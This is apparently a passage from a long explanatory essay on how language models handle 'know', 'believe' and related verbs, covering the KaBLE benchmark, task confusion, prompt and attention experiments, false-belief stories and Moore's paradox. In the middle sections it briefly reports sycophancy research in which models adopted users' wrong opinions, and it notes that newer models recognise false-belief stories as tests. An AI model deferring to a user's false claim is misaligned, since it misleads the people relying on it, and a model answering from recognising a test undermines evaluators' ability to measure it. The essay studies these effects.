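Standard epistemic logic guarantees the second and third steps because it describes ideal reasoners, who know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. Real people often miss consequences of what they know. It is hard to imagine James missing this one, since he must have thought about the museum being closed to know that Mary knows it is closed. Still, the inference depends on a fact about James and not only on the meaning of "know", which is a good reason for KaBLE's key to accept "undeterminable" as well as "yes".

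That choice has a large effect on the score. A hypothetical model that answers "yes" for 300 of the 500 true sentences, "undeterminable" for 180 and "no" for 20 would score 96% under KaBLE's key. If only "yes" counted, it would score 60%, and a reader might conclude that the model had trouble with nested knowledge.

The preprint's text and table give different figures for how well models did on this question. The cause could be a difference in what counted as correct or a simple error, so it is safest not to rely on either set of figures. The question is in any case a poor test of factivity, because a model that answers "undeterminable" gets the same mark whether it understood the verb and was cautious about James or took "knows" to mean "believes".

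### Facts that a model cannot check

Most of these difficulties arise because models have their own information about KaBLE's sentences. The obvious remedy is to use sentences they have no information about.

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, who tested factive verbs on GPT-4 in 2023, later tested models' reading comprehension in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024). They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer correctly and, for each, gave models a one-sentence text containing an answer. One version of the text was accurate, another contradicted the facts, and a third was about something imaginary. In the paper's example, bigos (a Polish dish) is a stew in the first version and a cake in the second, and the imaginary zorg is a stew in the third.

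All the models scored nearly perfectly on the accurate texts, but this didn't show whether they had read them. On the contradictory texts, GPT-3.5 and one set-up of GPT-4 scored below 70 on the F1 measure. In 93% of the errors on these texts, the model declined to answer. Every model was again nearly perfect on the imaginary texts, which shows that they could read such sentences.

This last result calls for caution in interpreting KaBLE. If models decline to answer when a sentence conflicts with their stored information, some will choose "undeterminable" for a false sentence because of that conflict and not because they understood "believe", and KaBLE's key will mark them correct. Basmov and colleagues describe models in a similar position as frequently "right for the wrong reasons". The models they tested are long out of date, and they did not include "know" among their expressions, but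 their design could easily be applied to newer models and to "know".

If a test of "know" uses an invented word such as "zorg", a model may answer "undeterminable" just because no such thing exists. Using an ordinary but private fact avoids this problem, such as whether the museum in Mara's town is closed today. A test could present each sentence in the table as true and then ask whether the museum is closed.

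| Sentence to be taken as true | Correct answer | A model that answers otherwise may be |
|---|---|---|
| (No sentence, only the question) | Undeterminable | guessing |
| Mara knows that the museum is closed. | Yes | treating "know" as "believe" |
| Mara thinks that the museum is closed. | Undeterminable | repeating whatever the clause says |
| Mara is certain that the museum is closed. | Undeterminable | trusting confident people |
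| Mara thinks she knows that the museum is closed. | Undeterminable | reacting to the word "know" |
| James knows that Mara knows that the museum is closed. | Yes | losing track of nested knowledge |
| James believes that Mara knows that the museum is closed. | Undeterminable | overlooking the first verb |
| James knows that Mara believes that the museum is closed. | Undeterminable | overlooking the second verb |

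The instructions present each sentence as true, so the user's reliability should not affect the model's answer. "Mara is certain" separates confidence from factivity, which KaBLE's "I know" and "I believe" cannot do. The two sentences that mix "knows" and "believes" show whether a model follows the derivation step by step. Half of the questions should ask whether the museum is open, so that "no" is the correct answer after "Mara knows that the museum is closed" and a model gains no advantage from a tendency to say "yes". The order of the three options should also vary.

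A test can also measure trust directly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes prompts that state how often a source is right about comparable questions before giving the source's answer. A factivity test could likewise state that Mara is right about opening hours 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. A model that judges by her reliability will say "yes" more often as the figure rises, whichever verb the prompt uses. If a model understands "know", the figure should make no difference after "Mara knows", because someone who is usually wrong about opening hours is still right about the ones she knows.

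The truth axiom also implies that if p is false, no one knows p. In KaBLE's unscored questions, a bare "no" did not show whether a model had made this inference. An item to test it could state that the museum is open, that Mara has good evidence that it is closed, and that she says she knows it is closed, then ask whether she knows it is closed. Because the model has been given the fact, it does not have to choose between Mara's word and its own information. The only correct answer is "no", and a model that says "yes" has mistaken a sincere, well-supported claim to know for knowledge.

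## KaBLE's questions about false beliefs and the 2026 retest

KaBLE scores its questions about believing a falsehood, but not its questions about knowing one. In the simplest questions about belief, which researchers call belief confirmation, a user writes "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asks, "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The correct answer is "yes", even though the claim is false.

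### Why "yes" is correct

The question is about the user, who has just stated the belief. Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, but people can believe falsehoods, so that has no bearing on the answer. A model that answers "no" because the claim is false may be reasoning like this:

1. It is false that p.
2. If the user believes that p, then p.
3. Therefore the user does not believe that p.

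The second step is Bp → p, which is the truth axiom with belief in place of knowledge. Belief confirmation can therefore detect a model that treats "believe" as factive. But a model could also answer "no" without reasoning this way, if it instead answers whether p is true. Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion.

Belief confirmation is also very easy. A program with no concept of belief could get every item right by always answering "yes", or by checking only whether the question repeats the opening statement. Because the task is so easy, a high score is little evidence that a model understands belief, and a low score needs an explanation.

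### The 2025 results

Many models had low scores. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports figures from the journal version of the KaBLE study. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek's R1 confirmed over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. Random choice among "yes", "no" and "undeterminable" would be right a third of the time, so something led R1 to give the wrong answer systematically.

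The same models did far better when the false belief was someone else's. Those released since GPT-4o averaged 95% on false beliefs ascribed to James or Mary, but 62.6% on those that users ascribed to themselves. Nature Asia gives the average drop in performance from true to false beliefs for both generations of models.

| Models | Drop when the user believes p | Drop when James or Mary believes p |
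|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4o | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o and later | 34.3% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost overcome the problem with James's and Mary's false beliefs, but had barely improved with the user's. This difference is hard to explain if the models lacked the concept of belief, since Mary's beliefs can be false in the same way as the user's.

Adding "really" to the question also reduced the share of false beliefs that Llama 3.3 70B confirmed, from 94.2% for "Do I believe that p?" to 63.6% for "Do I really believe that p?" If the journal version kept the preprint's answer key, which also accepts "undeterminable" for the second question, the drop came from the model answering "no" more often, not from greater caution. As in Buckwalter's experiments, "really" is ambiguous. The question may be about whether the user is sincere, or it may imply that the belief is mistaken.

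### Why it matters who holds the belief

People often say "I believe that p" to put p forward, not to describe their own minds. Someone who says "I think the stove is still hot" is usually warning the listener about the stove. A sensible listener responds by talking about the stove, and a model trained on many such exchanges may do the same. "Does Mary believe that p?" is an ordinary question, but people rarely ask someone else what they themselves believe, so a reader may suspect that "Do I believe that p?" is a clumsy way of asking whether p is right.

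*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of sycophancy, also found a difference between the first and third person, but in the opposite direction. The study gave seven models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". On average the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, and they did so less often when the opinion began with "They believe".

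"I believe" thus made models accept falsehoods in one experiment and reject them in the other. The results are compatible because the questions were different. Wang and Li's team asked about the facts, and the models tended to give the user's opinion. KaBLE's questions are about what the user believes, but the models tended to answer with the facts. Models may treat "I believe that p" as an invitation to discuss p, and then either agree with it or correct it. This would explain both results, but it is speculative, since the two studies used different models and different kinds of claims.

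### How the press and experts read the finding

According to Nature Asia, the models corrected users instead of acknowledging the users' beliefs. Some news reports reversed this. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* opens with a summary saying all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", but the press release reproduced directly below it gives the opposite account. The Independent's *ChatGPT can't tell the difference between beliefs and facts* reported that chatbots did not consistently identify false beliefs and were therefore more likely to spread misinformation. But the newer models were usually right when asked directly whether false sentences were true.

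A developer who relied on these reports might train models to challenge false claims more readily, and those models would probably score lower on belief confirmation.

Three outside experts commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School said that models confuse attributing a belief with verifying a fact. He recommended that they first register what the user thinks and then, if appropriate, correct it. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia wrote that models prioritize their stored facts over the user's beliefs. Both descriptions are close to task confusion, which Nguyen and Salim tested for nine months later.

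Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid concluded that models have trouble distinguishing conviction from truth and a limited ability to link knowledge to truth. The second conclusion does not follow from the belief confirmation questions, which involve no claim to knowledge.

In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, the study's senior author, also suggests that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the person they are talking to. In his example, a user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. He says ChatGPT asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth. The user's question is better than KaBLE's because a model cannot get it right just by saying "yes". A good reply could give 10% and add that it is wrong.

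### Eighteen ways to state an opinion

KaBLE's belief questions use only the verb "believe". In August 2026, Nguyen and Salim repeated the first-person questions with 18 expressions, always in the form "I ___ that p. Do I ___ that p?" They gave all 1,000 of KaBLE's sentences to ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and counted only "yes" as correct. The expressions fall into four groups:

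- Positive belief: "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"
- Confidence: "am confident", and "am X% confident" with six values of X from 0 to 100
- Evidence: "vaguely remember", "was told" and "read online"
- Negation: "don't believe", "don't think", "don't suppose" and "seriously doubt"

For each expression, the gap between a model's accuracy when p is true and its accuracy when p is false should be zero, because the truth of p is irrelevant. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 50 percentage points for "vaguely remember", 49 for "am certain" and 28 for "believe". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so models were more accurate when p was false.

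The models differed widely. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93%, so both had almost no problem to begin with. Three of the four Qwen 3.5 models, the most recent of the ten, confirmed between 28% and 35%. Six models had gaps of 17 points or less and three had gaps of at least 57, so the average gap of 28 points is not typical of any of these nine. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the open models' results vary so much that it is risky to guess how the closed ones would do.

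"Yes" was always the first option in the main experiment, so a preference for the first option could have distorted the scores. When Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to second or third place, the gap remained in every model. This rules out position on the list as the cause of the gap, but not a general tendency to say "yes".

The five largest models confirmed at least 73% of statements, and typically more than 90%, whenever the stated confidence was between 0% and 80%. At 100%, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones. The correct answer is the same at 100% as at 80%, because a person can be completely confident of something false. But a claim of complete certainty sounds more like a claim about the facts, which may have prompted the models to check them.

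Nguyen and Salim compare this with Zhou's *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), from which they adapted their expressions. Zhou added 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" to factual questions. The models were 7% less accurate with phrases expressing high certainty than with those expressing low certainty, and factive verbs also lowered accuracy. In a popular set of training data, the confident phrases tended to occur in questions and the hesitant ones in answers, so the models may have been imitating how people write online. The comparison is loose because the models had to supply a fact in Zhou's test but only confirm a statement in Nguyen and Salim's.

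### What "seriously doubt" reveals

The result for "seriously doubt" helps identify which question the models were answering. A model that replaced "Do I seriously doubt that p?" with "Is it true that p?" would say "yes" when p is true and "no" when p is false. Since "yes" is always correct, its gap would be positive, as it is for "believe", but the actual gap was negative.

Now suppose that the model answers whether the user is right. It then says "yes" when the user doubts a falsehood and "no" when the user doubts a truth. This produces a negative gap for "doubt" and a positive one for "believe", as Nguyen and Salim found. They describe task confusion as the model answering whether p is true, and that description needs a small correction. At least with "doubt", models seem to have answered whether the user's opinion is correct, which is the same question as whether p is true only if the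 user affirms p.

### What the models wrote before answering

The models could write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Nguyen and Salim had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort 9,000 of these passages by their main strategy. The tested models checked whether the claim was true in 42.9% of the passages, analysed the wording of the statement in 28.6%, noted that the question repeats the statement in 16.8%, gave little or no reasoning in 9.4%, and treated the belief as too personal to determine in 2.1%. When Nguyen and Salim sorted 200 passages by hand, they agreed with DeepSeek on 82.5% of them.

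When models fact-checked a false claim before answering, they were correct only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they did not. The gap was much smaller for true claims, as expected if the models were checking claims and reporting the result.

In one passage, Gemma 3 12B was responding to a question about a user who supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. In its first sentence, the model misread the question as asking whether the statement is true. It then accurately corrected the pope and the religion, and answered "no".

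The difference between 25.1% and 75.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, as Nguyen and Salim acknowledge, the same features of a question might both prompt fact-checking and make the question hard. Second, they count a passage as fact-checking if it checks the claim and uses the result to judge whether the user's belief is correct. When the claim is false, such a passage will nearly always lead to "no", so the category is partly defined by the error.

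Some of the remaining passages are also confused. In one, Llama 3.1 8B wrote that the question was whether the statement is true, and that the statement had already been given as true. It answered "yes", which counts as correct, but it had misread the question just as Gemma had. Fact-checking also cannot be the whole explanation, because nearly a quarter of the answers without it were wrong.

### Telling models not to check facts

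Nguyen and Salim tested whether fact-checking causes the errors by adding one of three sentences to the prompt. The first required fact-checking, the second made it optional ("may or may not"), and the third defined the model's job as answering the question about the user's stated belief, not fact-checking. They used representative expressions from each group. The table shows accuracy on false claims, averaged over the ten models.

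| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Optional | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive belief verbs | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

Instructing the models not to fact-check raised accuracy in every row, and by 32.4 points for the positive belief verbs. For "believe" alone, the models' individual scores average about 62% without the instruction and 93% with it.

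The instruction that forbids fact-checking also reminds the model that the question is about what the user believes, so either part could explain the improvement. But the other two instructions contain almost the same reminder, and requiring fact-checking lowered accuracy, while making it optional raised accuracy by only 8.5 points for the positive belief verbs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from forbidding fact-checking.

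Accuracy on true claims also rose, from 86.2% to 94.5% for the positive belief verbs. The instruction reduced the accuracy gap between true and false claims from 37.9 points to 13.8 for these verbs, and from −14.7 to −2.5 for "seriously doubt".

Nguyen and Salim also warn that, outside a test, someone could use the same sentence to stop a model from correcting misinformation. Carrasco-Farré's suggestion avoids this problem because a model can acknowledge a belief and still say that it is false.

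### Suppressing attention to the claim

Nguyen and Salim then looked for signs of fact-checking inside the models. As a language model produces each word, it weights the earlier pieces of text, called tokens, and draws more information from those with larger weights. This weighting is called attention. For each false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to the words of the claim.

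The share was higher before wrong answers than before right ones in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. In the largest Qwen model, it was 7.1% before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones. Longer claims take up more attention, but the difference remained after Nguyen and Salim adjusted for length.

This is only a correlation, so they also intervened. They subtracted a constant from the score that determines how much attention each token of the answer gives to each token of the claim. Because the weights depend exponentially on the scores, subtracting 2 multiplies the weight by

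e<sup>−2</sup> ≈ 0.14

before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The claim stays in the prompt, but the model draws much less on it directly while writing its answer. They chose the best of four constants for each model using 50 questions, and then measured its effect on others.

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. To check whether the change had simply made the model more inclined to say "yes", Nguyen and Salim also asked it whether the false claims were true, where "yes" is the wrong answer. Its accuracy on those questions fell only from 83% to 80%, so a tendency to say "yes" can explain little of the gain.

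The method hardly helped the other nine models. Averaged over true and false claims, eight changed by about one point or less, and Llama 3.2 3B got slightly worse. Three of the eight were already above 94%, so they had little room to improve, but that does not explain why the method failed in the smaller Qwen models. One possible reason is that the intervention still lets the rest of the prompt draw on the claim, so information about it reaches the answer indirectly. The experiment therefore shows that direct attention to the claim contributes to the error in one model, but it does little to explain why the others fail.

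### A missing concept or the wrong question?

The failures on belief confirmation have two main explanations. Models may lack a proper concept of belief, and so be unable to make sense of someone believing something false. Or they may have the concept, or enough of it for this task, but answer a different question from the one they were asked.

The results for James and Mary favour the second explanation, and so does the instruction experiment. When a single sentence told the models not to fact-check, nine out of ten confirmed at least 87% of false beliefs worded with "believe". One sentence cannot teach a model what belief is, so these models already had whatever they needed to answer correctly.

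But the experiment does not show that the models already had a concept of belief. A model told to ignore the facts could pass by comparing the two sentences and repeating the user's words. Nguyen and Salim controlled for a general tendency to say "yes" in the attention experiment, but not in this one. For future work, they suggest asking "Do I not believe that p?" after "I believe that p". The correct answer is "no", so a model that had merely become more agreeable would get it wrong.

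Looking inside models gives better evidence that they can represent beliefs. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave open models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and asked either what colour Anna thinks the cup is or what colour it really is. The models could answer both questions, and the researchers identified two parts of the computation that made this possible. One part holds a colour, whether believed or real. A separate part, active at the end of the question, selects which of the two to report.

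They showed this by copying the selecting part from a text about a different object in a different colour. A model that was about to give the cup's real colour then always gave the colour Anna believed it to be, never the colour of the other object. When they removed the part that selects beliefs from the model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy about Anna's belief fell from 95.6% to zero. When the question did not indicate whether it was about Anna's belief or the cup's real colour, the models usually gave the real colour.

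If models generally work like this, a model could represent a user's belief correctly but select the facts instead when it answers, which is how task confusion would appear in its internal processing. However, Steele and colleagues studied only named characters, and their texts stated the cup's real colour. In KaBLE, the believer is the user and the model learned the facts in training, so the same mechanism may not be responsible.

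Young children, who tend to treat "think" as if it were factive, may be making a similar mistake. Psychologists have often taken this as a sign that the children do not yet understand belief, or the grammar of sentences about it. Lewis, Hacquard and Lidz (*LL&D*, 2017) argue that the children do understand "think" but misjudge the speaker's point, because adults so often use the word to talk about the world. The children did better when the context emphasised beliefs. An instruction not to check facts may help a model for the same reason, although the children also struggle with other people's beliefs, which the newer models handle well.

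Task confusion probably explains most of the errors, at least in the models that Nguyen and Salim tested. Such confusion also makes belief confirmation a poor measure of whether a model understands "believe", because the score mostly depends on whether the model recognises what the question is about.

### Can you remember something false?

Nguyen and Salim count "yes" as correct for all 18 expressions, including the one with the largest gap. This is questionable because philosophers usually treat "remember" as factive, like "know". If they are right, nobody can remember that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade, because he didn't. A user who says "I vaguely remember that he did" only seems to remember it, so "no" is a correct answer to "Do I vaguely remember that he did?"

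A model could reach this answer by an inference that is valid for "know" but wrong for "believe". Under Nguyen and Salim's key, it would then lose a mark even though it had understood "know".

The evidence about ordinary usage is mixed. *What is the folk concept of remembering?* reports experiments in which the concept of remembering held by native speakers of ten languages largely matched an analysis on which a person remembers an event only if it happened. Dranseika (2018) also tested this requirement against people's usage in *False memories and quasi-memories are memories*, whose title indicates that false memories can count as memories. Liefke and Werning (2022), in *Factivity variation in episodic memory reports*, argue that whether "John remembers a woman dancing" implies that a woman was dancing depends on whether John's original experience was accurate, not on the verb itself.

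These studies mostly concern memory of events, whereas KaBLE puts statements of general fact after "remember that". The adverb "vaguely" also matters, because people often use it to signal that they might be wrong. "I vaguely remember that p" can therefore mean little more than "I have a faint impression that p", and on that reading "yes" is right even when p is false. Since both answers are defensible, a fair answer key would accept both or leave the question unscored, as KaBLE does with "I know that p".

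Factivity probably doesn't explain most of the gap, however. The gap for "am certain" is 49 points, only one point smaller, even though people can be certain of falsehoods. But factivity may explain some of the errors that remained when Nguyen and Salim forbade fact-checking. Models then confirmed 80.7% of false claims with the positive belief verbs but only 62.0% with "vaguely remember". If remembering requires truth, a model cannot settle whether the user remembers p without considering whether p is true. Repeating the test with "seem to remember", which is not factive, would show whether factivity contributes to these errors.

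The retest doesn't include "know" among its expressions, so it provides no direct evidence about the verb with the strongest case for being factive. Adding "know" would also help to distinguish models that are confused by the task from models that grasp factivity. The table shows how three invented models would respond to a false claim.

| Invented model | "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" | "I know that p. Do I know that p?" |
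|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the user says | Yes | Yes |
| Answers whether p is true | No | No |
| Treats "know" as factive and "believe" as not | Yes | No |

To pass, a model would need a small gap between true and false claims for "believe" and a large one for "know", and only a model that distinguishes the two verbs would have both. A model that takes "know" in Hazlett's looser sense would look like the one that repeats what the user says. The instructions would therefore have to make clear that "know" applies only to truths or, better, testers could ask the model to explain its answer.

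## Indirect tests using stories and odd assertions

Models often get KaBLE's questions about belief wrong because they answer whether the claim is true instead. A test can avoid this by never asking about the claim. It can have the model complete the last sentence of a story, or judge whether a strange remark makes sense. Researchers tried both methods in 2026.

### Finishing a story about a moved object

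In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues used short stories like the false-belief tasks psychologists give children. In one, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home wanting the wine, and the story breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". The right ending is "garage", but if David watches Marta move the wine, it is "fridge".

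The 192 stories came from a 2023 study in which 613 people each completed one. They comprised 12 plots in 16 versions each. The versions differed in whether the character saw the object being moved, which place the story mentioned first and which it mentioned last. They also differed in whether the final sentence described what the character thinks or where the character looks, as in "David looks for the wine in the".

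The models did not have to write an answer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log Pr("garage") − log Pr("fridge")

The result is positive if the model favours the garage. A model that tracks what David saw should give a positive result when he was out of the room and a negative one when he was in it.

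| | Correct endings |
|---|---|
| Guessing between the two places | 50% |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Best of the 41 models | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

In 14 of the 41 models, all of which were open-weight, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. A model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted by training) was about 8 percentage points more accurate on average. The amount of training text made no reliable difference. The researchers also tested seven larger models, with around 50 to 70 billion parameters. All seven responded to what the character had seen, but the best was right only 73.4% of the time.

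These models came from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which newer ones have replaced, and the study left out the leading closed models, so its scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The comparison with people is more useful because it tests how much of this ability a learner could get from text alone. No model fully accounted for the human answers. Even after taking a model's log odds into account, the researchers could predict people's answers better if they also knew whether the character had seen the move.

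### What "thinks" hints

The wording of the last sentence mattered too. People named the old place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". The difference was 1.02 on the log-odds scale, so "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the old place by

e<sup>1.02</sup> ≈ 2.8

Someone who would otherwise choose each place half the time would choose the old one nearly three-quarters of the time. The models had the same tendency, with an average effect of 1.6 and a median of 1.08, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

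Trott and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Chemla's proposal that "thinks" can hint that the complement is false. The reasoning behind the hint goes roughly like this:

1. "David knows that the wine is in the fridge" takes it for granted that the wine is there. "David thinks that the wine is in the fridge" does not.
2. Speakers who take something for granted normally choose the verb that conveys this.
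3. A speaker who says "thinks" therefore probably does not take it for granted that the wine is in the fridge.
4. If the speaker can be expected to know where the wine is, the speaker probably believes that it is somewhere else.

Linguists call such a hint an anti-presupposition. It should be strong in these stories, because the narrator has just told us where the wine is. It is still only a hint, since one can say "David thinks it's in the fridge, and he's right". "Looks for" does not compete with a factive verb, so it should not carry this hint.

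The hint helps when David was out and misleads when he saw the move. Each situation makes up half of the stories, so a model's overall accuracy may barely show the effect.

However, the experiment compared "thinks" only with "looks for". Characters in stories often look for things where they then find them, so "looks for" may have pushed answers towards the new place. A model may also have learned that "thinks" often introduces mistakes, without comparing it to "knows". Trott and colleagues suggest that models could pick up this association from text.

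Adding the ending "David knows the wine is in the" would help to decide. "Garage" cannot make that sentence true, whether or not David saw Marta move the wine. "Fridge" makes it true if he saw the move. If he was out, neither word makes it true, because he does not believe the wine is in the fridge. A model that treats "know" as factive should therefore favour "garage" much less after "knows" than after "thinks" when David was out. The researchers would need human answers for comparison, because a reader might still write "garage" in that case. That would be protagonist projection, in which "knows" describes only how things seem to David.

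The effect of "thinks" on people was close to the middle of the range for models, but the effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. A model can learn what a word hints at from how people use it, whereas working out what David saw may require a mental picture of the events. These models had learned more about how people use "thinks" than about who could have known what, which bears on Jacob's question of whether factivity belongs to verbs or to states of mind.

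Newer models can recognise such stories as tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that models that reason before answering sometimes describe a story as "a classic example of a false belief test". A model that recognises the test may recall the usual answer, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that it worked out what the character believes.

### Moore's paradox

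In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to remarks such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The remark is absurd to assert, even though it could easily be true. There is nothing odd about "It is raining, but Robin doesn't believe that it is" or "It was raining, but I didn't believe it."

Moore's explanation was that people who assert something imply that they believe or know it. Someone who says "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" therefore denies having a belief that she implied she had by asserting that it is raining.

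A second version uses "know" and runs "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." This also sounds wrong, though perhaps less so. The need to believe what one says does not explain why, because Mara could believe both halves of the remark if she believed that it was raining but realised that her evidence was too weak for knowledge.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson defends a stricter rule, the knowledge norm of assertion, on which one should assert that p only if one knows that p. To follow it, Mara would have to know the whole of her remark, which is impossible:

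1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Mara knows that it is raining and that she does not know it.
2. Kp and K¬Kp. Whoever knows two things together knows each of them.
3. ¬Kp. This follows from K¬Kp by the truth axiom, since what Mara knows must be true.
4. Kp and ¬Kp contradict each other.

The third line depends on knowledge being factive. If Mara could know something false, she could know that it is raining and also "know", wrongly, that she does not know it.

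The rule also explains the version with "believe", if knowing requires believing. To follow the rule, Mara would have to know that it is raining, and so believe it, and also know that she does not believe it.

Another reason to accept the knowledge norm is that "How do you know?" is a natural reply to almost any assertion. The main difficulty is that we do not normally blame people who assert something false on excellent evidence. Defenders of the norm can reply that these people have broken the rule but have a good excuse, like a driver who speeds because the speedometer is faulty.

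Other philosophers prefer weaker rules. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) consider a rule that people should assert only what they have proper justification for. They give the example of someone on a glass skywalk who has seen the inspection results but still expects the glass to give way. Under this rule, she may properly say, "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is."

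| Rule | "It is raining, but I don't believe it" | "It is raining, but I don't know it" |
|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you believe | Breaks the rule or is false | May be proper |
| Assert only what you have justification for | May be proper | May be proper |
| Assert only what you know | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

### Moore's paradox as a test for language models

Zheng and colleagues carried out the first test of Moore's paradox on language models. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen 3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with and without reasoning before the answer. The models had to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely made a remark, and then say whether it made sense. There were 200 claims, such as "The side gate is closed", and each had three endings:

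- "but that's okay", which is coherent
- "but I don't believe that", which is Moore's kind of remark
- "but it isn't", which is a contradiction

Overall, the models accepted the coherent remarks most often, Moore's remarks less often, and the contradictions least often, which is the same ranking people give. With reasoning, every model family accepted Moore's remarks less often, but Gemma and K2 still accepted them about half the time.

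To test whether the models had simply memorised that "but I don't believe that" is a bad ending, Zheng and colleagues reworded the ending and put other material between the two halves of each remark. No model family accepted the altered remarks more often than the originals, although a few individual models did.

The next version keeps the same words but changes what Robin is doing. Each pupil in a class has to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet contains the sentence "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud is not the same as asserting it.

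The classroom might make any remark seem more acceptable, so they also tried a coherent remark and a Moorean one whose first half was not on the worksheet. The table shows how many percentage points the classroom added to the share of "yes" answers.

| Robin's remark | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| A coherent remark | +6 | +15 |
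| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

Robin is speaking for herself when she says "It's my turn", so the worksheet doesn't make that remark acceptable. Most models distinguished the two cases, which they could not have done by judging the wording alone.

### Rule or reasoning?

A model could get these answers right by reasoning about what Robin believes and would say, or by drawing on what philosophers have written about the paradox. The second explanation is plausible because the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

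To tell these possibilities apart, Zheng and colleagues asked each model to play two roles. As the speaker, it rated how likely Robin was to make various remarks in each of 12 situations. As the listener, it was given a remark and rated how likely each situation was. A listener who reasons about the speaker should follow this formula:

Pr(situation | remark) ∝ Pr(situation) × Pr(remark | situation)

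The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term comes from the speaker's role. If it is zero, the whole product is zero, so a listener should rule out any situation in which the speaker would never make the remark.

Most models did not do this. In one situation, as in the skywalk example, Robin has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. As speakers, nearly all the models accepted her saying what she believes, that the skywalk is not safe. Haiku, the Gemma models and all but the smallest Qwen model rejected her saying, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." As listeners, these same models accepted that the remark could come from someone in her position. With reasoning on, models acting as listeners accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to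 34%.

This is a good test because it compares a model with itself and does not depend on which rule of assertion is correct. But the result has a more charitable explanation. A listener who has already heard an odd remark has to find some explanation for it, and may consider situations in which a speaker would seldom make it. However, the 12 situations included reading aloud and teasing a friend, which were better explanations. It would help to know whether people's ratings in the two roles are more consistent than the models'.

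The models' written reasoning also suggests that they were recalling a rule. Zheng and colleagues used another model to classify the steps in 1,741 passages of this reasoning. When the prompt gave no special context, the models named the paradox, or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, and concluded that the remark made no sense in 70% of the passages. When the context excused the remark, they usually reinterpreted its first half as a quotation, or the whole remark as the expression of an inner conflict. The models never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert in these passages. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is only supporting evidence.

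Someone who relies on a rule can still understand. Moore himself explained these odd assertions by saying that sincere assertion implies belief, and a philosophy student who cited that rule would get full marks. The weakness is applying the rule without considering the person who made the remark.

One of the examples given of this weakness is doubtful. Haiku rejected the skywalk remark in about half of its passages, and Zheng and colleagues treat this as applying the rule too rigidly when the context makes the remark acceptable. But the remark is acceptable only if people may assert something they have justification for but do not believe. Haiku was right to reject it under both the belief norm, which Haiku followed as a speaker, and Williamson's knowledge norm.

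### Belief, not knowledge

The study tests belief, not knowledge. In every Moorean remark it uses, the speaker denies believing something, and Zheng and colleagues leave the versions with "know" for future work. Their results so far do not show whether models treat "know" as factive.

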